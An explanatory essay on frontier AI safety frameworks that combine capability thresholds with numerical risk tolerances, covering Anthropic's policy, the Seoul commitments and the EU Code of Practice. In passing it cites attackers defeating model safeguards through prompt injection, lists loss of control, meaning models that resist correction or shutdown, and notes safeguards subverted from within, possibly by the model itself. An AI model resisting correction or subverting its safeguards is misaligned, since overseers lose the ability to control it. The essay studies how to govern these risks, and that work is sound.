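# Combining capability thresholds with probabilistic risk acceptance criteria for frontier AI

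## Capability thresholds, risk estimates and why frameworks combine them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them must repeatedly decide whether to train a model further and whether to release it. Since 2023, many of these companies have published rules for these decisions, and California and the European Union have begun to require such rules by law. The rules draw on two kinds of test. In one, testers measure what the model can do and compare the result with a level of ability the company set in advance. In the other, analysts estimate how probable and how severe a serious harm would be, and compare the estimate with the most risk that the company or a regulator will accept. A hybrid framework uses both kinds of test to make these decisions.

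*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows international standards in defining risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Comparing a one-in-ten chance of a bruised shin with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal fall requires both the probability and the severity of each. Koessler and colleagues found that companies, in their early policies, mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and rarely how likely that harm was. A model with such a capability may never cause harm if malicious people lack access to it or if society has strengthened its defences.

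### The basic terms

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, fixed in advance, at which stated safeguards or a halt become necessary. Parents use something similar when they decide to lock up the medicines as soon as their toddler can climb onto a chair. They act on the climbing, which is easy to see, without estimating the chance of a poisoning.

Some danger remains even with the lock, because somebody may leave the key in the door or a visitor may put down a handbag with pills in it. The risk that remains after safeguards is called the residual risk.

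A risk tolerance is the most risk someone will accept, stated as a probability of harm of a given severity over a given period. A town council that builds a sea wall high enough for everything short of a one-in-200-year flood has in effect set its risk tolerance at a 0.5 per cent chance of flooded streets in any year. Koessler and colleagues, among others, call a risk tolerance a risk threshold.

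Risk acceptance criteria are any tests, numerical or not, that people use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A patient's informed consent to an operation is a non-numerical example. Risk tolerances are risk acceptance criteria, and so are capability thresholds, because they permit going ahead only if the model's ability is below the threshold or adequate safeguards are in place. Koessler and colleagues leave out thresholds of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure, but they consider it such a poor guide to risk that it should only be used to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

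### The if-then commitment

Companies usually write their capability thresholds into if-then commitments: if the model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place. To give the commitment force, the company also promises to delay release or stop training until Y is ready.

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first such policy from a major AI company, its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The idea came from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tested models for dangerous abilities. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic's models at the time were at the second level. The third would apply to a model if it had a success rate of 50 per cent on a list of tasks that tested for early signs of autonomous self-replication, or if access to it would substantially increase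 the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. A model at that level needed stronger protection against theft, and intensive expert testing before release. Anthropic committed to pausing if its ability to build models outran its ability to meet these requirements.

The second of those conditions is worded as a capability threshold but is a judgement about risk, and Anthropic did not quantify "substantially". The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gave no figure for probability. The earliest capability thresholds therefore already depended on a risk tolerance, although the policy stated only the severity part of it.

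By mid-2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May of that year, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text. Each company agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to publish a safety framework by the next summit. Under a note at the end, companies could define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors, but it should be possible to check whether a model had crossed them.

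Companies also commit to continue developing or deploying a model only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy it at all. A company that defines its thresholds purely by capability cannot meet this condition by measuring capability again, because safeguards may leave the capability unchanged and affect only who can use it. The company also has to judge the remaining risk, even if it doesn't put a number on it. At the same summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

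The fullest worked example of an if-then commitment appeared four months after Seoul in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea. He calls the triggering ability a tripwire. In his example, it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A company may deploy a model with this ability only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice. It may store the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company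 that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor store it.

Karnofsky saw a political advantage in this form, because people who expect the dangerous ability soon and people who expect it never can sign the same commitment. The second group expects it to require little of them beyond testing. He also acknowledged that nobody could ever completely rule out that a given model had crossed a tripwire, and that the form suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents.

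Most companies chose the capability option offered at Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve published company policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise requires providers to define risk tiers by model capabilities and lets them add risk estimates.

### What each test lacks

A capability threshold does not show how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. Suppose two companies have the same threshold for biological weapons and the same safeguard, a filter that blocks dangerous requests. If one company's filter fails for one determined user in a thousand and the other's fails for one in three, both have technically met the commitment, but the remaining risk can differ greatly in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected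 developers' own results on prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written input to get round a model's safeguards. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, what resources they have and how well society has prepared, and a test of the model does not measure any of these.

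Companies that set thresholds without estimating risk may also treat different dangers unequally. Thresholds for hacking ability and persuasion can look equally strict but correspond to very different amounts of expected harm. A risk tolerance expresses both dangers in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, which Koessler and colleagues consider one of its main advantages.

Experience has weakened the supposed advantage of capability thresholds, which is that a company can tell when a model has crossed one. Anthropic (2026), looking back over two and a half years of its policy, reported that fixed capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not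 settle the matter either. Karnofsky, by then working at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would visibly cross. Anthropic had switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence either way. The precaution was defensible, but a yes-or-no threshold cannot represent that uncertainty.

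A risk estimate can account for both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, since analysts can put one probability on the model having a dangerous ability and another on the safeguards failing. But the estimate may be far wrong. Frontier models have caused few serious incidents from which to calculate rates, so analysts depend on modelling and expert judgement. Their estimates may omit entire routes to harm that nobody has thought of. The information they need is also divided between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might attack and with what means.

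Small errors in a risk estimate can compound, because analysts often break a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of each. For a biological attack, the steps might be conceiving the plan, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. If each of these five probabilities is three times too low, their product is 3⁵, or 243, times too low. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but a shared mistake, such as underrating how much the model helps at every step, pushes all five in the same direction. When analysts expect a harm only once in 100,000 years, they will not observe enough events to correct the estimate in time.

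A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to estimate a low risk, and the uncertainty lets it do so without any obvious error. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or separate assessors for separate steps of the estimate who do not see how their answers combine. Neither approach helps if all the experts lack the same data.

Some people think these difficulties are no reason to wait. OECD.AI's account of the AI Action Summit, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that some participants answered the objection that AI is too new by pointing out that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair argument for stating a risk tolerance early, but a weaker one for letting today's estimates decide a release without any other test. Combining capability thresholds with risk estimates does not remove the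 uncertainty, because the model's measured capability is an input to the risk estimate, and doubts about the measurement carry over into the estimate. The combination does give a company a second line of reasoning, with assumptions about attackers and safeguards written down where others can dispute them.

### Three ways to layer the tests

A company can use its risk tolerance to set capability thresholds in advance. After stating the tolerance, it builds a risk model, which maps the ways a capability could lead to harm, and estimates the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance without safeguards. It then looks for safeguards that would bring the risk back within the tolerance. When a decision is due, staff need only measure the capability and check the safeguards. US nuclear regulators work in a comparable way when they use general safety goals to judge whether new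 requirements for all plants are necessary. Setting thresholds in advance has the advantage that the company does the risk calculations once, without the pressure of a particular launch. But the thresholds become outdated if attackers grow more numerous or a safeguard proves easy to defeat, and they stay outdated until someone repeats the calculations.

A second arrangement is to apply both tests at every major decision. The company judges whether it can proceed first by the capability threshold and its safeguards, and separately by comparing estimated risk with the tolerance. This catches thresholds that are out of date or were badly placed to begin with. It takes more work, since every decision needs a fresh estimate, and the framework needs a rule for which test takes precedence when they disagree. Exceeding the tolerance need not stop the company from proceeding. It could instead require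 the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to commission further outside testing.

In the third arrangement, the capability threshold acts as a screen. Every model takes the capability tests, but only those that reach or come near the threshold get a full estimate of their residual risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar sequence in company frameworks, which usually call for a capability evaluation before safeguards are applied and, afterwards, either a residual risk analysis or a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. These frameworks often express their estimates in words, so the similarity is more in the order of steps than in any numerical comparison. Screening saves scarce analysts for the models that need them. But if the screen wrongly clears a model, nobody estimates its risk, so a company that screens has reason to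 set the threshold well below the capability it fears.

A company could combine these arrangements by deriving its capability thresholds from a risk tolerance, using them to screen models, and then weighing the risk estimate for a screened model alongside the threshold when it decides. Koessler and colleagues recommend using a tolerance mainly to set capability thresholds. As a supplement, they allow risk estimates to inform decisions, but not to determine them until the estimates become more reliable. That seems the right starting point given the evidence about both kinds of test, though Anthropic's difficulties with its own thresholds make the case for relying mainly on capability weaker than it was in 2024.

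### The decisions a builder must make

Anyone who builds a hybrid framework has to settle the following.

- Which harms count, how severe they must be, over what period and in what territory, and who has the authority to set the tolerance.
- Whether the tolerance applies to the total risk or to the marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a stated comparison case.
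- How to divide a total tolerance among different kinds of harm, among models, and among developers who may all be adding to the same danger.
- Which abilities trigger a response, and how large a safety margin to leave for errors in measurement and later improvements to the model.
- Which safeguards each threshold requires, and what evidence would show that they work.
- Who estimates the residual risk, by what method, and whether they compare the tolerance with a central estimate or with a more cautious figure.
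- How to layer the tests, and what happens when the threshold verdict and the estimate verdict disagree.
- Who records and checks the decision, and what new information obliges the company to reopen it.

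## What the EU Code of Practice asks a provider to decide

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a company makes many of these decisions in a set order. The Code specifies some, such as which dangers every company must consider, and leaves others open, above all how much risk is too much. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the rules on risk in the Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Markus Anderljung, one of the chapter's vice-chairs, had earlier recommended with Koessler and Schuett that companies use a risk tolerance mainly to set capability thresholds, and the chapter also puts capability first.

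### Legal position and signatories

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced general-purpose models. A provider is a company or other body that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. A risk is systemic under the Act if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the businesses and people who depend on those models.

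The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with this duty. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission reports that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as adequate for this purpose. The Code is meant to give signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance, but under its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same duty and must show by other means that it meets it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duty through its AI Office, which can demand documents, run its own tests of a model and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026).

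In September 2026, the Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not show which chapters the other 21 signed. Several of them are small firms, and the Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so the number of companies that will go through its procedure is probably well below 21. Meta and Zhipu.ai, which had joined the Seoul commitments, are not on the list. Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats in *AI Act*.

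### From scenarios to an estimate

A provider must complete the full risk procedure at least once before it puts a model on the market, and again if something seriously undermines its earlier conclusion. During training it runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses itself, such as a given amount of training compute or a stage of development. Poor results in these tests can bring the full procedure forward, but the provider must complete it before release whatever the results.

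The provider first lists the systemic risks the model might pose. Under Measure 2.2, it then develops scenarios for each risk, in appropriate number and detail. For harmful manipulation, a scenario might be a campaign in which thousands of automated accounts each hold long private conversations with voters in the weeks before an election.

Next the provider gathers evidence. Some of it doesn't concern the particular model, such as records of past incidents, expert panels, forecasts, and studies of the capabilities of other models on the market. The rest comes from testing the model under Measure 3.2. The tests may assess the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do), its effects, or a combination of these. Samwald and colleagues suggest a wide range of methods, including human uplift studies, which compare how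 well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. The provider must also do some open-ended testing, because tests designed to find only expected problems will miss others.

Measure 3.3 requires the provider to connect this evidence to the scenarios through risk modelling, which means setting out the paths by which the harm could occur. In the election scenario, somebody must want to run such a campaign and get the model to cooperate despite its safeguards. The accounts must reach enough voters, and the conversations must change enough minds to matter. Tests of the model can provide evidence about the safeguards and the persuasion, but not about how many people would attempt such a campaign. The Code includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of systemic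 risk, and information about them has to come from the other kinds of evidence.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. A provider that follows the chapter cannot substitute a capability test for this estimate, but it may express the estimate in words. The Code's examples include a single score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry such as an unlikely event with high impact, and a matrix with ranges of percentages and euros.

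This freedom makes providers' risk estimates hard to compare. One company may call a one-in-20 chance "unlikely" while another reserves the word for one in 1,000, and the Code has no scale that would show the difference. Verbal estimates also lose the advantage that Koessler and colleagues saw in risk tolerances, which is that they put different dangers into a common unit, because nobody can add a "moderate" to an "unlikely but high". However, the Code requires providers to use estimation methods that are at least state of the art, which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. If numerical methods become clearly better than verbal ones, a provider that still writes "moderate" may have trouble defending its choice, although for now the Code's own examples are a good defence.

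### How Measure 4.1 defines acceptable risk

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to state and justify what risk it will accept. The provider must do this in its Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk. For each risk, it must normally define measurable levels of risk, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do.

A tier may also include the model's propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures, but it cannot consist of a risk estimate alone. Karnofsky's tripwire for weapons of mass destruction has roughly the permitted form. It combines a capability with a probability of success, but that probability applies only to someone who is already trying. A provider could define its tiers this way without estimating how often people will try.

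Tiers must also be measurable, a term the glossary does not define. Anthropic's trouble with its own fixed levels suggests that this condition is hard to meet. A tier such as "gives substantial help to a novice" is not measurable until the provider has chosen a test and a score that counts as substantial.

At least one tier must be higher than anything the model has reached. Under Measure 1.1, the provider must outline the safeguards it would need at each tier, including the one it has not reached, and estimate when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, given with the assumptions behind it. Whenever a new model reaches the top tier, the provider must define another one above it. Otherwise the framework could run out of tiers, because capabilities can improve within months.

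Reaching a tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable, because safeguards may still contain it. The provider therefore has to explain separately how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Two different explanations seem to satisfy the text. The provider could accept the risk as long as the safeguards for the tier are in place, which is an ordinary if-then commitment. Or it could require both those safeguards and an estimated residual risk below a stated probability of a stated harm, which would make its policy a hybrid framework.

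Measure 4.1 does not require the second version, and the Code sets no numerical tolerance. The Code requires the provider to take the results of its risk analysis, including the estimate, into account, but the provider decides how much weight to give the estimate. Every signatory must therefore produce the two main components of a hybrid framework, capability tiers and a risk estimate, but does not have to compare the estimate with anything in particular.

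### The four specified risks and the overall risk

Four systemic risks are on every provider's list, and for these the provider must define tiers:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model could make an attack or accident with such weapons or materials much easier to bring about or much more damaging.
- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
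- Cyber offence. A model could enable large and sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation. Through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, somebody could use a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Capability tiers fit some of these risks better than others. Building a weapon of mass destruction takes expertise that few people have, so it makes sense to base a tier on whether a model supplies it. Loss of control depends heavily on what a model is inclined to do, and a very capable model that reliably accepts correction may be safer than a weaker one that resists it. Providers will probably rely heavily on the option of adding propensities to a tier for this risk. Manipulation is the most awkward case, because a mildly persuasive model with 500 million users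 could do more damage than a highly persuasive one with 500 users. The Code recognises the number of users as a source of risk, but a provider still cannot define its manipulation tiers by that number alone.

For any other systemic risk, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code's examples of risks to look for include major accidents, threats to privacy, harm to public mental health and the concentration of power. It gives no example of an alternative criterion. A provider might decide that a privacy risk is acceptable only if the model reveals no personal data from its training set in a fixed number of extraction attempts.

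Each risk must be acceptable, and so must the overall risk. A provider that would accept any one of the risks may not accept the total. For example, if it puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in 1,000 for each of the four specified risks, the total is about one in 250. Measure 4.1 requires the provider to explain how it judges the overall risk but does not give a method. If the estimates are in words rather than numbers, it is hard to see how the provider could judge the overall risk except by looking at the four separate judgements and forming an impression.

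### The safety margin

When the provider applies its criteria, Measure 4.1 requires it to leave a safety margin that takes three sources of uncertainty into account. The sources of risk may change after the assessment, for example if the model's capabilities improve. The assessment may underestimate what the model can do, and people may circumvent the mitigations. A bridge engineer posts a weight limit well below the load at which the bridge would fail for similar reasons. Steel rusts after the inspection, the inspector may have missed a crack, and a driver may take a heavy lorry round the barrier.

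The sources of the risk may change after the assessment, because a model often becomes more capable once developers give it further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. An assessment that was accurate in March can understate the risk by September.

The assessment itself may be wrong. Samwald and colleagues mention under-elicitation, in which testers fail to draw out everything a model can do, perhaps because they gave it poor instructions or too little time. They also tell providers to consider how accurate similar past assessments have been. A company whose last three assessments underestimated the risk should leave a larger safety margin in the fourth. This is one of the few places where the Code requires a provider to learn from its own record, which is possible only if the provider has kept its past assessments and checked how accurate they were.

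Lastly, the safeguards may fail. Outsiders may get around them or switch them off, and the Code also accounts for subversion from within, possibly by the model itself.

The margin has to be appropriate for the risk, but the Code does not specify its size or where in the reasoning it belongs. A provider that fears a model completing 60 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks could build the margin into the tier by setting the trigger at 45 per cent. Or it could build the margin into the estimate by comparing a pessimistic figure, instead of a central one, with its tolerance. The first method works well against capabilities that grow or that testers have underrated. It does little about safeguards that fail, since the trigger does not measure how strong the safeguards are. For that the provider needs a margin in its estimate of the remaining risk, or stronger safeguards than the estimate seems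 to call for. A provider that uses both methods should record what each margin covers, because otherwise it may count the same uncertainty twice and leave out another.

### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A provider that finds them unacceptable could have to stop training a model, or stop its own staff from using one it has not released.

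If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the provider must make them acceptable before it proceeds. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the risk identification, risk analysis and acceptance determination.

The Code sets no limit on the number of rounds of assessment. Repeating the assessment is reasonable if the safeguards have improved, but it also gives an unacceptable model more chances to pass by mistake. If each assessment wrongly clears such a model one time in ten, the chance that at least one of three independent assessments clears it is about 27 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real rounds are not independent and fixing a weakness lowers the true risk. Still, a provider that passes on the third attempt has weaker evidence than one that passes on the first with the same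 score, and ought to use a larger safety margin.

Measure 4.2 requires a single answer, acceptable or not acceptable. A provider that uses both a capability threshold and a risk estimate may get two different answers. The Code has no rule for which one takes precedence, though one of its recitals endorses precaution where the data do not allow a complete assessment. The provider has to write that rule itself, as part of explaining how it uses its criteria.

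### Changes from the third draft

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote three drafts. The second appeared on 19 December 2024, according to the Commission, and the third in March 2025. The AI Act called for a final text by 2 May, but it came out on 10 July. By then the 13 experts had received comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

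The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required providers to analyse the severity and probability of each risk and compare the results with "pre-defined" acceptance criteria. Providers were to use this comparison only to "inform" their decision, but other commitments in the draft obliged them to keep risks within acceptable levels, so they could not simply disregard a bad result. The final text is stricter on this point. Under Commitment 4, a provider bases its decision on its acceptance determination, and Measure 4.2 lets it proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

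The Code became looser elsewhere. The third draft committed providers to bring risks down to acceptable levels "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". Under the final Commitment 5, safeguards need only ensure that risks are acceptable. A provider that has reached the level it set as acceptable no longer has an explicit duty to reduce risk further, even where it could do so with little effort. The provider's choice of level therefore matters more than it did in the draft.

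The treatment of tiers seems to have changed too. A summary by the legal information service Lexis+, based on a draft from before the May deadline, describes providers separating risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers and stating how safeguards would make a risk acceptable. Under the final text, which drops this division, a provider defines at least one tier that the model has not reached and explains what follows from each tier. This is more flexible, because a provider does not have to call a tier unacceptable when good safeguards could make a model in it safe enough. However, readers of a framework can no longer expect to find a tier labelled "unacceptable".

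The drafters had also decided against performance indicators. They said in the third draft that readers should not expect any in the final Code, and that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The lack of a numerical tolerance fits this approach, in which providers give reasons and the AI Office reads them.

### Filling the gaps with a template

METR, which earlier helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, has written a template framework for companies that want to follow the Code (METR, 2025). The template is in the public domain, so any provider may copy it. An early version followed the Code's third draft, and METR updated the template on 13 August 2025, a month after the final text appeared.

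The template turns the Code's commitments into the chapters of a company policy. Its part on risk assessment covers, in order, risk identification and analysis, the acceptance determination, and estimated timelines for reaching higher tiers. Other parts cover the effectiveness of safeguards, the qualifications and resources of model testing teams, monitoring after release, and who in the company is responsible for what. This arrangement usefully separates whether a company has a safeguard from how well the safeguard works, since the two are easy to confuse.

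The hardest part to fill in is the acceptance determination. An invented entry for biological weapons shows how much a provider has to add to the wording of Measure 4.1:

- Tier reached: people without laboratory training do no better at a set of laboratory tasks with the model than with a search engine.
- Tier not yet reached: in a controlled trial, such people complete the tasks at least twice as often with the model.
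- Trigger: the company acts as if a model had reached the higher tier once the trial shows a rate one and a half times as high, to allow for under-elicitation and later improvements.
- Safeguards at the higher tier: filters on biological questions, checks on who may use the model without them, and protection of the weights against theft by criminal groups.
- Use: a model in the higher tier is acceptable only if outside testers have failed to defeat the filters within an agreed time, and if a cautious estimate of the residual risk is below the company's tolerance.
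- Justification: why meeting these conditions keeps the risk acceptable, and how it fits into the overall risk.

Most of these lines go beyond what the Code prescribes. Under the Code, a provider could leave out the figure for the tolerance if it could justify the rest of the entry. The invented entry contains a precedence rule because a model has to pass both tests. If the cautious estimate is too high, the company may not proceed, even if the outside testers fail to defeat the filters. The entry still lacks the tolerance itself. A template can include a space for that figure, but it can't determine how much risk other people should bear.

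### Who sets the tolerance

The obvious criticism of this arrangement is that the regulated companies decide what counts as acceptable. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is enforcing the rules against definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare across providers. She points out that providers choose what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible but leave them to each provider rather than the EU.

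Defenders of the Code can reasonably reply that a company that has fixed its criteria in advance can no longer decide, after a disappointing result, that the result was acceptable all along. Companies face pressure to launch as release approaches, and a written tier is harder to reinterpret than a general intention to be careful. The provider must also justify its criteria and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. A criterion that no model could fail would be hard to reconcile with the Code's instruction to read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

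The provider must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. A company that finishes testing a month before release could therefore set its criteria "in advance" when it already has the results. It may also revise an existing framework, as long as it records how and why. This lets the AI Office see the change, which has some value, but the Code does not forbid it. The protection would be much stronger if providers had to finalize a model's criteria before starting its main tests.

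Setting a tolerance early also doesn't make it the right one. If a company chose a lax tier two years ago, applying it consistently gives little reassurance to the people who would suffer from an attack, because they have no part in setting it. The Code requires a provider to state whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decision to proceed, and by what process, but it appears to allow the provider to answer that they have none.

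The AI Office has begun to narrow slightly this freedom to set risk tolerances. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reported that, at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the Office said providers may rely on clauses about marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such decisions could gradually give providers a shared idea of what risk is acceptable. Until then, two signatories can build equally dangerous models and apply different tolerances while both following the Code.

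## Stating how much risk is tolerable

The EU Code lets providers describe their risk tolerances in words instead of numbers. A number is easier to compare and to dispute, but only if the provider also states the severity of the harm and the time period. Otherwise, "one in 10,000" could be the chance of one death or of a million, in the next hour or the next century.

### What a usable tolerance contains

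A complete tolerance has the form "the probability of harm of at least S in one year must not exceed p". In symbols, if H is the amount of harm in a year:

P(H ≥ S) ≤ p

Whoever writes the tolerance chooses the severity S and the probability p. An invented example for biological weapons is: "Our models must not raise the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people, anywhere in the world, by more than one in 100,000."

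The tolerance in this example refers to deaths, which people can count. Koessler and colleagues also allow a tolerance to refer to a dangerous event, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The chance of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the chance of deaths. But deciding what chance to accept is harder, because a group with a weapon might kill nobody or a hundred thousand people.

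How strict a risk limit is depends on the period it covers. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 adds up to about one in 100 over a decade, so a reader who mistakes a yearly limit for a ten-year one will think it ten times stricter than it is. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months, which fits the business cycle, but they point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A company could account for this delay by counting each year's harm from every model it has ever released.

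The tolerable level of risk also depends on the area it covers. US nuclear regulators consider people within one mile of a plant when they judge the risk to individuals, and people within 50 miles when they judge the risk to the population. A model that anyone can reach over the internet has no such radius, so the tolerance for its risk may have to cover the whole world.

The tolerance also needs a rule for which harms to attribute to the model. At a minimum, a harm should count only if it would not have happened without the model. But a general-purpose model contributes a little to many harms, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a tolerance could cover only direct effects. It would then include a poisoning planned with a chatbot, for example, but not the hardship of workers who lose their jobs to AI. This makes the estimate manageable but leaves out much of what people fear from AI,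 and a company that adopts the rule should say so.

Finally, the tolerance must limit either the total risk or the risk that AI adds. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyber-attacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the added risk. They would state this limit in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a danger that only AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control, total and added risk are the same.

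### One number or a curve

Under the biological example, an attack that kills 1,001 people counts the same as one that kills ten million. A company could stay within the limit even if most of its remaining risk came from the most catastrophic attacks. It could also stay within the limit while making attacks that kill 900 people quite likely.

Regulators in other industries often avoid this by setting several pairs of severity and probability, which together form a frequency-severity curve. An activity is acceptable only if its estimated risk is below the curve at every point. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the Dutch nuclear regulator, whose limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N². Three points on that curve are:

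- 10 deaths (N = 1): one in 100,000 a year.
- 100 deaths (N = 10): one in 10 million a year.
- 1,000 deaths (N = 100): one in a billion a year.

At each step the deaths rise tenfold and the permitted probability falls a hundredfold. If the regulator cared only about the average number of deaths, the permitted probability would fall just tenfold, since ten times the deaths at a tenth of the chance gives the same average. The steeper fall reflects the regulator's aversion to large accidents. Many people share this aversion. A plane crash that kills 300 people shocks a country more than 300 separate road deaths do.

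Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts estimate an activity has a one-in-200,000 yearly chance of killing at least ten people and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing at least 100. The activity is within the limit for ten deaths but exceeds the limit for 100 deaths by a factor of ten. Analysts who checked only the limit for ten deaths would have missed this.

A curve requires an estimate at every point, and the estimates are least reliable at the severe end, where there are few or no incidents to count. For frontier AI, the evidence can probably support only two or three points.

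### Three zones

A single limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it is just below the limit. Many industries therefore use two limits, which create three zones. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

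A plant with a risk of one in 200,000 would be in the middle zone. Its operator would have to fit a £50,000 valve that halved the risk, but could probably refuse a £500 million rebuild that lowered it by 1 per cent.

The scheme grew out of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and has since spread to industries including aerospace and shipping. Critics say that "reasonably practicable" is vague and that the rule makes people too cautious and stifles innovation. For AI, a middle zone would have the clear benefit of restoring something like the duty, dropped from the final EU Code, to keep reducing risk.

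However, the scheme needs more accurate estimates than AI companies have. The two UK limits are a factor of 100 apart, and small errors in estimating each step of an attack can compound to more than that. A model that seemed to be just inside the broadly acceptable zone could belong in the unacceptable one. An AI company that borrowed the three zones would have to put its lower limit much further below the upper one, or compare a deliberately pessimistic estimate with both limits.

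### Where the figures come from

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways regulators decide how much risk is tolerable. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as driving. Some weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries or countries, which may explain why so many set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year.

Copying limits from other industries works less well for large accidents, because the limits differ so much that an AI company could follow established practice and still choose between very different levels of risk. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of one in a million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat one in a billion as unacceptable.

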